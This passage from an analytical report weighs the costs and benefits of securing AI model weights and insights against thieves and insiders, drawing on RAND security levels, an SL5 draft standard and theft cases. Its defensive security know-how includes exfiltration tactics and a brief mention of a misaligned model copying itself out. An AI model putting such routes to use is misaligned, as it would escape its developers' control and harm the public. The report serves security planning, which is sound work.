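*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says this four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts don't have to agree at the end, and the organisers use the median after the first round so that one extreme answer doesn't dominate. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the experts hold the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence.

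A lab could use the same method for each attack route. Suppose its experts think that an outside group has a 30% chance of getting into the network this year, a 20% chance of reaching the weights once inside, and a 50% chance of copying them out once it has reached them. The chance of theft is

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3%

If the experts think an egress limit would cut the attacker's chance of completing the last step to 10%, the chance of theft falls to 0.6%. The lab can then score the limit like any other control. The experts have to estimate the chance of each step assuming that the attacker completed the one before, or multiplying the estimates will give the wrong result. The experts also need to know which class of attacker they are judging, because a group that can get into a well-guarded network is probably better than average at the later steps too.

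The ranges matter as much as the best guesses. If the low estimates for the three steps are 10%, 5% and 20%, and the high ones are 60%, 50% and 80%, multiplying them gives a range from 0.1% to 24%. That exaggerates the uncertainty, since all three steps are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Murray and colleagues instead had a computer draw random values from each expert's ranges many times, which shows how often each result occurs. A lab can do the same for two controls and count how often each comes out ahead. If one comes out ahead only 55% of the time, the estimates give little basis for ranking it above the other.

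Murray and colleagues found that their experts differed widely in how confident they were, so a lab also has to find out whose ranges to trust. It can test experts with calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the expert doesn't. These can come from the lab's own records, such as how many accounts lacked MFA in March or how many days the last twenty urgent fixes took. If an expert gives 80% ranges for ten such questions, about eight should contain the right answer. An expert whose ranges are accurate has less than a 1% chance of getting four or fewer right, so a result that low is a good reason to widen that person's ranges or give them less weight. Ten questions can't reveal mild overconfidence, and giving accurate ranges for questions about the lab's records doesn't prove that someone can judge a foreign intelligence service.

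The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, and two rounds took weeks or months. Murray and colleagues also tried a faster method, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, simulated five different experts. Its probabilities were close to the human ones, but it gave lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers, and its uncertainty ranges were narrower. A model could draft estimates for experts to criticize, but its ranges shouldn't replace theirs.

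A lab can save more time by asking experts only about the steps each control affects. With four routes of four steps each, estimating every step once at the start and again for each of six controls would take 112 answers per person. If each control affects only two steps, 16 starting estimates and 12 revised ones are enough. The head of monitoring should explain how monitoring works but shouldn't be the only person to estimate its value, because they have a stake in the answer. Irregular had to disclose its interest in audits for the same reason.

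## What does securing the weights cost, and what does each level buy?

Experts can estimate how much an egress limit reduces a thief's chance of success only if they know how it works and what ordinary traffic it would delay. The same is true of every other protection for model weights. These protections all aim to reduce the number of places where a thief could find the weights in readable form, or the number of ways to get them out.

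### Fewer copies and narrower access

A lab may have more copies of a model than its managers realise. During a long training run, it saves checkpoints of the model at intervals so that it can resume after a crash. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy, as FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out, and existing data-centre standards don't sufficiently cover access to checkpoints. Researchers may make more copies for experiments, and the servers that run the model for customers need copies too.

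At SL2, RAND calls for labs to keep the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and to track every copy. At SL3, the weights move to dedicated machines. Reducing the number of copies is probably the best-value weight protection, because it mostly takes staff time and many later measures depend on it. Guarding one copy well achieves little if last month's checkpoint is on an ordinary file server.

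Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. A researcher can send it prompts, and an engineer can adjust it by submitting training data to a program that trains the model and returns only the result. At SL3, staff reach the weights only through software of this kind, which offers a few simple operations and contains as little outside code as possible. Someone who steals an engineer's password can run those operations but can't copy the weights. At SL4, the outside connections run on specialised hardware, because RAND doesn't consider software alone secure enough for critical points at this level.

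Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters less if access is narrow enough that most of those people can't copy the weights.

### How slow does the exit have to be?

An egress limit works by making theft take too long. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection, and a terabyte is 8 trillion bits:

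| Speed of the connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At a gigabit per second, a thief could finish copying the weights overnight. At a megabit per second, the lab would have three months to notice. If it had a 5% chance of noticing each day, it would have a more than 99% chance of catching the slow theft before it finished, but a less than 1% chance of catching the fast one. Limiting the transfer rate therefore makes even mediocre monitoring much more useful.

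A larger model takes longer to copy, but a thief can shrink the file first. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 cuts the copying time from 93 days to 23, though it makes the model somewhat worse. A lab should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest version worth stealing.

The model's ordinary output needs bandwidth too. A token of English text takes up roughly 32 bits, so one megabit per second can serve about 600 people at 50 tokens per second each. Serving a million people at once would take 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to transfer a terabyte in 83 minutes. A cap on total customer traffic that was high enough for such a service would therefore not stop a theft by volume alone. The thief would still have to disguise the weights as answers and collect them, which other controls can make difficult. But the cap itself only restricts theft through channels that normally carry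 little traffic, such as the exit from a research cluster or a storage system.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different channels. The first description can be correct for a research cluster, and the second for a popular chatbot.

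The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues relies heavily on an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave. It explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Where this is false, a lab needs other controls. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers or combining many results into one. They want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an intruder has taken over the software undetected. They leave the speed of the cap as an open question.

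### Protecting weights in use

Encryption protects stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in an isolated part of the hardware that even someone with an administrator's password can't read. Before receiving the decryption key, the chip provides signed proof of its identity and the software it is running. It then decrypts the weights internally and encrypts any data it sends out.

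RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step for weight security, although it was not yet ready for everyday use. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the chips on sale. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the computer's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. The makers' security promises also exclude physical attacks. An intruder might also leak data by combining several operations that are each allowed. To prevent this, the chip could check that operations come in an approved order, or the lab could run only larger, merged programs that it has verified as a whole. Merging programs doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the software more complicated.

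Tamper-resistant hardware defends against attackers with physical access to the chip. It detects attempts to open or probe the chip and can respond by erasing sensitive data. Chips also give off faint radio signals, and a state may be able to use these to reconstruct what the chips are processing. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for shielded racks that weaken the signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Gekker and colleagues propose dedicated hardware protection for settings where even confidential computing is too weak, such as highly sensitive national security work.

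An isolated network has no connection to the outside world, so a thief needs physical access, an accomplice or a delivery that has been tampered with. Isolation is the strongest protection against remote intrusion and the hardest to combine with selling a product. Even at SL5, RAND exempted the copies that serve customers from isolation, and recommended developing devices that could run a model without releasing its weights. Until such devices exist, a lab that isolates its research copies but serves the same model online still risks remote theft of the online copy.

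### From SL2 to SL5

RAND's levels combine these measures with many others. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions | Should stop | Staff | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, physical login keys, outside reviews | Most opportunistic professionals | Qualified people always available | Little loss |
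| SL3 | Dedicated machines, narrow interfaces, several people to approve sensitive access | Crime syndicates and insiders | Larger team that has faced persistent attackers, elite outside testers | Some loss: no free access to weights |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware egress limits, confidential computing | Most standard state operations | People who can find unknown flaws and have dealt with intelligence agencies | Significant loss |
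| SL5 | Completely isolated network, formally verified key hardware, very few permitted suppliers | Most top-priority state operations | Supervision of everyone who enters, protection for key people | Severe loss |

RAND describes the loss of productivity at SL4 and above. The milder entries for SL2 and SL3 are inferred from the security measures. At SL5, if a critical system fails, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault. The lab also keeps no backup method for recovering its encryption keys, so losing a key could mean losing a model.

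Higher levels also require more independent layers of security, so that an attacker who exploits an unknown flaw in one layer still has to get through the others. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a state-backed team has a 70% chance of getting past any one layer, and the layers fail independently, the team gets through two layers 49% of the time, four 24% of the time and eight 6% of the time. Going from two to four removes about 12 percentage points per added layer, and going from four to eight removes fewer than 5. The later layers can still be worth buying, but only if a theft would do more damage than is needed to justify the earlier ones. In practice the layers wouldn't be fully independent, so eight would protect less than this.

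The case for buying a whole level is strongest for the lowest levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, but on SL4 and SL5 their views ranged from "SL3 is enough against everyone" to "nothing would seriously slow a top-priority state operation". They also agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones matter most, so a lab that can afford only half of SL4 has no agreed ranking to choose by.

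RAND recommends properly implementing one security level before spending on the next, because strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. It makes an exception for measures that take years, which a lab in a hurry should start while it is still working on the lower levels.

### Published prices

Few public cost estimates help a lab price a security level. RAND's overview lists measures without prices, and the SL5 standard gives no cost estimate for any of its controls. The only figure found for SL5 is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, where Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, puts the construction of full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States at "tens of billions" of dollars.

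That figure is hard to use because it appears to cover whole facilities, not just the extra cost of securing them. Suppose a secure site costs $30 billion and an ordinary one with the same computing power costs $27 billion. A lab that needs a data centre anyway pays $3 billion for the security. If a theft would cost the lab and the rest of the world $21 billion, as in the earlier example, the security is worth buying if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 14 percentage points over the life of the building. If the whole $30 billion counted as the price of security, it wouldn't be worth buying even if it cut the chance of theft from 100% to zero. A lab that asks a builder for a quote should ask for the price of both a secure site and an ordinary one, so that it can work out the difference.

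SIA's *Securing Data Centers* (2025), from a trade association of security companies, gives an old rule of thumb that physical security alone costs 1–1.5% of construction, or $100–150 million on a $10 billion site. SIA adds that many projects now need more, and that outdated budgets often force builders to cut security late. The association's members sell this equipment, but it is plausible that many projects need more than the rule allows. The rule describes ordinary data centres, so shielded walls and racks would raise the percentage further, though these sources don't estimate by how much.

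Staff costs are easier to approximate. Jeffrey (2024) recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that Anthropic once had two people working part-time on security. By early 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double the team soon. Assuming each person costs $500,000 a year, a team of 60 would cost $30 million a year. The team surely did much more than guard weights, but salaries seem to be a small expense compared with a secure building.

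A lab that suspects an intrusion may also have to stop a cluster to investigate, and FAI notes that the lost computing time complicates this decision. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a day costs $4.8 million. A lab that has not agreed in advance who may order a stop could hesitate for hours while a thief copies the weights. FAI also warns that monitoring methods used on ordinary office networks may not keep up with the volume of data inside an AI cluster, which is another reason to rely on a simple cap on data leaving the cluster.

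### The SL5 standard

The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 contains 43 controls, written as additions to a catalogue of security controls the US government already uses. Fourteen concern purchasing and the supply chain, which fits the draft's focus on what a lab has to plan years ahead. Meeting all 43 would not bring a lab to SL5, because the draft also relies on most of the existing rules for highly secure government systems, which it leaves to later versions.

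The design's outer zone is an isolated network for the lab's most sensitive research, which may connect several sites through encrypted links. It contains "weight enclaves", where the most capable models train and run. Each enclave stays within a single building and sends data out through the hardware cap, except for larger transfers, which leave on encrypted disks. These limits would make it much harder to train one model across several sites. One speculative workaround is to carry updates between sites once a day.

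This design is meant to confine the loss of research speed to the enclaves. In the outer zone, staff can still experiment quickly, and AI models can write and run code in sandboxes without full human review. In an enclave, only tested and signed programs may run, and nobody may write code interactively. These restrictions would probably most hurt researchers who study a model's inner workings, since they need direct access to its weights and often don't know in advance which calculation they will want next.

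The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Visitors pass through double doors that let in one person at a time, and at least two authorised people must always be present. These features would be difficult to retrofit, so a lab choosing a site today has to decide whether it may need such rooms in 2028.

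Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their draft standard may not work. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned, so the draft requires labs to hold outside data in a separate area for screening while research on detection continues. It is also unclear whether suitable chips will be available in time, and how much assurance a lab gains from certifying its own buildings, as the draft allows. Security chiefs from OpenAI and other companies contributed to the standard, which makes it more practical than one written entirely by outsiders, but contributing didn't mean endorsing it.

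Government guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US standards agency, examines threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations.

### A national sprint

Nevo argues that market forces alone won't bring labs to SL5. He proposes a programme led by the White House, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as counterintelligence. The military research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. US intelligence agencies and Cyber Command would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers can't use.

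Under the building programme, the government would first study whether a highly secure AI data centre is feasible, then pay for small pilot sites, and build full-scale ones only if the pilots succeed. The pilots would run finished models but not train new ones. In an emergency, they could also house a model found after training to be too dangerous to leave in an ordinary data centre.

The pilots are the most attractive part of the plan for a lab with a fixed budget. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, so a small site could protect the most dangerous model without the expense of a full-scale facility. A pilot would also produce the cost data that are missing today. Its weakness is that the model sits in the lab's ordinary systems throughout training, so a state could steal a late checkpoint before anyone moved the finished version to the protected site.

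Nevo says that developing these tools would not in itself slow AI progress, since labs and agencies could decide later whether to use them. That is fair for research and pilots, but less convincing for the full-scale sites, which would tie up tens of billions of dollars and many scarce chips. If the programme went ahead, it would change a lab's own ranking, because controls the government had already developed would cost the lab less, but a lab can't count on that saving in this year's budget.

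### Where do OpenAI and Anthropic stand?

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said that neither fully met SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the labs' spending on security did not match how they describe the risks, and that the government should require them to do more.

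Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, since outsiders may rate a company too low if they miss some of its controls, or too high if they miss forgotten copies of the weights. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account, and the reviews don't appear to be public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. It mentions that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology.

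The objection matters little for state attackers, because Anthropic has conceded the main point. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It put nation-state attackers with chains of unknown flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with sophisticated insiders. It added that no frontier developer meets that bar and that it is investing heavily to do so. A company has little reason to understate its own security in public, so this is stronger evidence than the leaked ratings.

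The mention of insiders also matters for the rating, because SL3 is supposed to stop them. If "sophisticated" refers only to agents whom a state has planted or trained, Anthropic could leave them out and still meet SL3. If it includes any skilled employee with a grudge, the concession alone would put the company below SL3.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security among the measures for blocking a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend. An egress limit would make it harder for such a model to copy itself out, so a lab that scores the limit only by the human thieves it would stop will undervalue it.

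A lab near SL3 is probably better off finishing SL3 before spending on higher levels, except on controls that take years to build. SL3 protects against criminals, who are far more numerous than top-priority state operations, and the higher levels build on it.

### Is state-proof security worth the price?

Some people think that a lab should pay almost any price to keep its best weights from a hostile state. Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft could erase years of technological lead and intensify the race between countries. The argument is strongest for models that could do most of a lab's research themselves, which are the kind Thiergart and colleagues consider. A state that stole one would gain a research workforce that could build better models. Since a theft can't be undone, a lab couldn't fully make up for it by spending more on security afterwards.

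The opposing view is that no lab can protect weights in daily use from a top-priority state operation for years. It can bribe staff, tamper with deliveries and use flaws that nobody else knows about. The measures that might stop it would slow a lab so much that managers would be tempted to adopt weaker versions and call them equivalent. On this view, the money should go to limiting the harm after a theft. For example, a lab could keep the most dangerous knowledge out of its training data, or give software makers early access to a model that is good at hacking, so that they can fix flaws before a thief uses the model to exploit them.

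Cutting the chance of a theft by a quarter prevents as much expected harm as cutting the harm by a quarter. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of stealing a model and the theft would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 60 units. Better security that lowers the chance to 45% reduces the expected harm by 15 units, and so do preparations that lower the harm to 75. A more dangerous model raises the value of both equally, so the size of the loss can't settle this dispute. The choice depends on whether a dollar reduces the chance or the harm by the larger fraction, and there is no good measurement of either.

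Security can also be valuable if it only delays a theft, so "out of reach" is not a sufficient reason to stop spending on prevention. Suppose the harm from a stolen model halves each year, as other developers catch up and defenders prepare. Delaying a certain theft by two years then removes three-quarters of the harm. The assumption has some support, because if training methods keep becoming more efficient as fast as they did until 2023, a rival could train an equivalent model two years later with an eighth of the computing power. But the delay has to hold for each new model, because a state that fails to steal this year's model can try to steal next year's.

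A lab that reaches SL4 should withstand most of a leading state's standard operations, so a state that still wants the weights has to use one of its few top-priority operations to get them. That may be enough protection for most models, but it probably isn't for a model that can automate AI research, because a state would choose to use a top-priority operation on exactly that kind of model.

Limiting the harm from a theft also has weaknesses. Thieves can retrain a stolen copy to restore some of what the lab left out. Software makers may not fix flaws in their products in time. A lab that plans for a theft also has to admit that it expects its defences to fail, and few companies want to tell customers or investors that. So money taken from prevention doesn't necessarily buy more safety elsewhere.

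The two views lead to different purchases only above a certain price. Fewer copies, narrow interfaces and an egress limit on research systems cost little compared with a new building, and they help against criminals and insiders even if no lab can stop a determined state. Nobody has yet shown that custom chips and secure buildings work, so small pilots and options on suitable sites are easier to justify than full construction. If a lab expects to be able to train a model that would be disastrous in a state's hands, and none of these protections will be ready in time, it can also postpone the training. Postponement slows research and may lose the lab its lead over competitors, but it is the only measure here that rules out theft, because the weights would not yet exist.

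## How much do insider controls add?

Some people need access to a model's weights to do their work, and a lab has to decide how far to trust them. Their access creates three risks. A malicious employee can misuse it. A thief can take over an employee's account and gain the same access, even if the employee is loyal. Contractors and suppliers' workers also have access, although another company hired them and may not have checked who they were.

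The table shows how six common controls work against each kind of insider. The entries are reasoned from how each control works.

| Control | Malicious employee | Hijacked account | Contractor or supplier's worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least access | Limits what they can take | Limits what the thief can take | Yes: most need very little |
| Two-person approval | Yes, unless a colleague helps or doesn't look | Yes: the thief needs a second account | Yes, if it covers outside accounts |
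| Logging of powerful accounts | Only if someone reads the logs | Can reveal odd hours or places | Only if it covers outside accounts |
| Background checks | Little: they show only the past | No | Little, if the supplier does them badly |
| Leaving procedures | Partly: too late for files already copied | Little: close old accounts that a thief could use | Yes, if the supplier reports who has left |
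| Separation of projects | Limits the loss to one project | Limits the loss to one project | Limits the loss to one project |

Least access means that people have only the rights their current work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving administrators powerful rights for a stated reason and a short time, after which the rights are removed automatically. Suppose 1,000 people can copy a model's weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries that year is 9.5%, and it falls to 0.5% if only 50 people can copy the weights. The real reduction would be smaller, because a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on those 50.

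Two-person approval forces a thief to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. It can fail if someone who approves forty routine requests a day stops reading them. A lab can split its most important encryption keys so that no single person ever holds a whole key.

### Three cases and the cheapest fix

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for its AI data centres, so he had a legitimate reason to read the documents he later stole. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and began setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying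 and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The theft convictions stand, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

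Google learned of the theft from a tip, which The Wire China dates to 29 December, 19 months after the first upload that prosecutors alleged. Investigators then checked the activity logs of Ding's work laptop, which Google already had, and found hundreds of uploads to a personal account.

The cheapest control would have been an automatic alert whenever a work laptop sends many files to a personal account. Google already had software meant to stop confidential files from leaving, but Ding evaded it, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. An alert based on where files go would not have depended on recognising their contents. It might have worked less well at Google than elsewhere, because uploads to Google's own cloud are presumably common there.

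More expensive controls would have done little. A background check in 2019 would have come three years before the first theft, and an exit interview months after the last upload. Ding's case also shows how two-person approval can fail. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reports from the indictment that in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a US office on three days while Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. Someone willing to scan a colleague's badge for him may also approve his requests.

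The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a theft like that can go unnoticed for 19 months, a careful one could go unnoticed for much longer, and the cases that become public are probably the clumsy ones.

In the second case, the thief was hired under a false identity. North Korea places IT workers in Western companies this way, mostly to earn money for the state. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired one as a software engineer. He used an American's stolen identity and an altered photograph, and passed four video interviews and a background check. When his work laptop arrived, he began loading malicious software onto it, and the company's security team cut off the laptop's access the same evening. In 2025 a US court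 sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for keeping such workers' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. More than 300 US companies had employed workers through her scheme.

The background check failed because it examined the American, who had a clean record. The cheapest control is to hand over the laptop in person, after comparing the new employee's face with an identity document. If that costs $1,000 in travel for each remote hire, a lab that hires 200 remote workers a year would pay $200,000 a year. This check would not stop a slower method that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "candidate placement", in which a state trains its own people to become strong applicants, because those people can use their real names.

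The third case involved workers at outside companies that Anthropic pays to rate its models' answers and test them for weaknesses. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few of these workers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

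Limiting the contractors' key to their assigned models would have been the cheapest protection. They could still have exploited the flaw but would have gained little from it. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Earlier detection could therefore have shortened the incident by weeks, compared with a few hours at most for a faster response.

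The same workforce shows the limits of screening. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these outside companies, and many of the companies could not have screened out even low-skilled attackers. Suppose one worker in 10,000, or five people, intends harm, and a $100 check on every worker catches one of them. The lab would have spent $5 million and still have four malicious workers with access. Restricting what any contractor's key can do would cover all five, and would probably take a few weeks of engineering time.

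### Who counts as a sophisticated insider?

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers employees but leaves out "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic's policy defined these by access rather than skill, as insiders who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access.

In a public exchange with an Anthropic employee, a critic took this wording literally. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where managers and technicians can get to the machines. On the critic's reading, the exclusion could cover thousands of people at these three companies, which also build their own AI models.

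The employee had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights. The people left out under that reading would be mostly Anthropic staff, with some outsiders. The employee gave no total and did not know why the policy's wording was broader. The critic thought even the narrower reading left hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, with both the opportunity and a motive.

The broad reading makes the commitment easy to keep but nearly worthless against data-centre staff. The narrow reading is harder to keep because it commits Anthropic to stopping a cloud company's technician or executive who can reach the machines but has no permission to use the weights. The employee believed Anthropic met this standard but said the judgement was not theirs to make. The critic doubted it because a skilled team with unlimited time alone with a server can attack the hardware.

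Another participant replied that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff, however senior, can read a customer's data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in this claim. This is good evidence that the design stops staff who try to get in through software, but weaker evidence that it stops someone who opens the machine, since chip makers' own security promises exclude physical attacks.

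Both readings exclude the Anthropic researchers and engineers who work with the weights, so if Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used the same definition, Anthropic was below SL3 by its own account. The company could narrow the dispute by publishing how many people, inside and outside the company, could get a readable copy of the weights on their own.

### Secrets that people carry in their heads

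Algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights because a person can remember them and pass them on in conversation, without using the network. They also take up much less data. A limit of one megabit per second would make stealing a terabyte of weights take three months, but Ding's two thousand pages, as plain text, would get through in under a minute.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Five of the six new ones depend on someone seeing, hearing or remembering something: exploiting former employees, drawing out secrets in conversation, glancing at a screen, and conducting surveillance from outside or inside the building. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model leaks secrets. The experts the researchers consulted thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee.

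Researchers who leave a lab still know its methods, even if exit procedures recover their laptops. Suppose a lab has 400 researchers and 15% leave each year. That is 60 people a year, many of them going to competitors, and some may not realise which parts of what they know are secret. Ordinary job changes may therefore spread more insights than theft does.

The five insight security levels match the five classes of attacker, and each includes the measures below it. The main additions that affect staff are:

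| Level | What changes for staff |
|---|---|
| 1 | Little beyond ordinary account security |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with those who need it; the lab adds training, exit procedures and protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Formal lists of who may see each project, screening of new hires, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Two people present for the most sensitive material, approval for travel, disclosure of relationships, review of publications, searches on leaving secure rooms |
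| 5 | Government-cleared staff for certain insights, one top project per person, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Separating projects is the central measure at every level from the second upwards. If a lab has five equally valuable techniques, a disloyal researcher can give away all of them if everyone knows all five, but only a fifth of their value if each researcher knows just one. But AI research often advances when someone combines ideas from different projects, so a lab that separates them will miss some discoveries.

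AI assistants can undo this separation without anyone noticing. If a coding assistant can search all of a company's code, it may show a researcher on one project a technique from another. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products, so at a lab this is an everyday risk. An assistant needs the same access limits as the person using it. This rule costs little if the lab sets it before the assistant is widely used.

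A lab can choose different levels for its two assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. That split makes sense for most labs. Money spent on a few guarded servers protects the weights directly, while each further step for insights restricts hundreds of people and still can't stop them from talking. Many insights also lose their value quickly. If a secret's value halves every six months as rivals discover it themselves, a programme that takes 18 months to set up will protect only an eighth of today's secrets' value. It would also protect later secrets, so the case for it depends on how many valuable ones the lab expects to produce. The few techniques that would stay valuable for years may deserve a small separate project at level 3 or 4.

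### What has anyone measured?

There is very little evidence on how much insider controls add. Marsh McLennan's ratio for privileged access management, equivalent to 66% fewer claims, is the closest to a measured effect, but it covers all cyber claims rather than insider theft specifically. The ratings behind RAND's insight levels are the opinions of 20 experts. No published study appears to compare thefts at similar companies with and without an insider programme.

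Such a study would be hard to interpret anyway. A company that starts watching its staff will discover thefts it used to miss, so an effective programme could appear to increase theft.

Invented figures can at least show how the ranking would work. Suppose a lab puts the chance that an insider steals its weights at 4% a year and its own loss at $1 billion, for an expected loss of $40 million a year. Each control's score is the expected loss it prevents divided by its yearly cost. Removing unneeded access costs $2 million and halves the risk, so it scores 10. Two-person approval costs $4 million and cuts the remaining $20 million by 60%, so it scores 3. Software that looks for unusual behaviour costs $5 million and cuts the remaining $8 million by a quarter, so it scores 0.4. On these numbers, the lab should pay for the first two and skip the software. But if the theft would also cost the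 rest of the world $20 billion, the software scores 8.4 when everyone's losses are counted.

False alarms are a major drawback of that software. In a company of 3,000 people with one thief, software that wrongly flags 1% of honest staff each year will flag about 30 of them. Even if it always catches the thief, about 30 of the 31 people it flags will be innocent, and each may face an investigation.

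A lab can measure some insider controls itself. It can send its approvers 30 requests they ought to refuse. If they approve 24, the second signature stops about a fifth of improper requests, far below the 60% in the example, and a real thief would write more convincing ones. The lab can also count how many people have access rights they haven't used for three months, and how many hours pass before a departing employee's accounts close. These figures show whether the controls are working at all, but not how many thefts they prevent.

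### The costs of vetting

Lost research time is probably the largest cost. If access rules take 15 minutes a day from each of 1,000 researchers, the lab loses the work of about 31 people. At an assumed $1 million a year per researcher, that is about $31 million a year, far more than the software and staff in the example above. Only one of the 20 experts on RAND's panel listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the people who would lose this time had almost no input into the ratings.

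Strict rules may also put off recruits. A researcher who can choose between several labs may not accept travel permits, reviews of social media posts or housing on site. Nobody seems to have counted how many recruits labs lose this way, although a lab could ask candidates why they turned down an offer. If only one lab tightens its rules, it also risks losing researchers, and what they know, to a competitor with weaker security.

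Vetting can turn into discrimination by nationality. At RAND's fifth level, only people whom one country's government can clear, such as "cleared U.S. persons", may access certain insights. Many researchers at American labs were born abroad, and US law generally forbids employers to select staff by national origin. A lab might therefore need a government requirement before applying such a rule.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' examples of recruited insiders include Robert Hanssen, an American FBI agent who spied for money, and US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing information to China in exchange for bribes. Suppose a lab employs 500 people from a rival country and one of them is a spy. Excluding all 500 removes the spy and 499 honest colleagues, and the rival can still bribe someone else. Checks on debts, undisclosed jobs and outside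 companies apply to everyone and would have been more relevant to Ding, who was running a start-up while working at Google. However, a private company can't search intelligence files, and Gekker and colleagues treat vetting as something labs and governments have to develop together.

The tools that trace a thief also trace a whistleblower who reports a danger to a regulator or a journalist. One such tool is the "canary trap", in which the lab gives each group a slightly different version of a document to see whose version leaks. Separating projects also hinders whistleblowing, because fewer people can see enough to recognise that something is wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected reporting channels from the second level upwards, but the message monitoring and secrecy agreements at higher levels could make staff afraid to use them.

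That fear would also weaken security. Google learned about Ding from a tip, and Anthropic learned about its contractors the same way. A reporting channel costs far less than behaviour-tracking software, but it works only if people believe the lab won't punish them for using it. A lab can exempt reports to regulators from its secrecy agreements, and require someone outside the management chain to approve any search for the source of a leak.

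## What does monitoring buy?

Google's logs had recorded Ding's uploads for more than a year and a half before a tip led anyone to look at them. A record prevents nothing by itself. Someone, or some program, has to pick out the harmful event and act before the harm is done. The share of harm that monitoring prevents is therefore roughly a product of three numbers:

share prevented = coverage × detection rate × chance of acting in time

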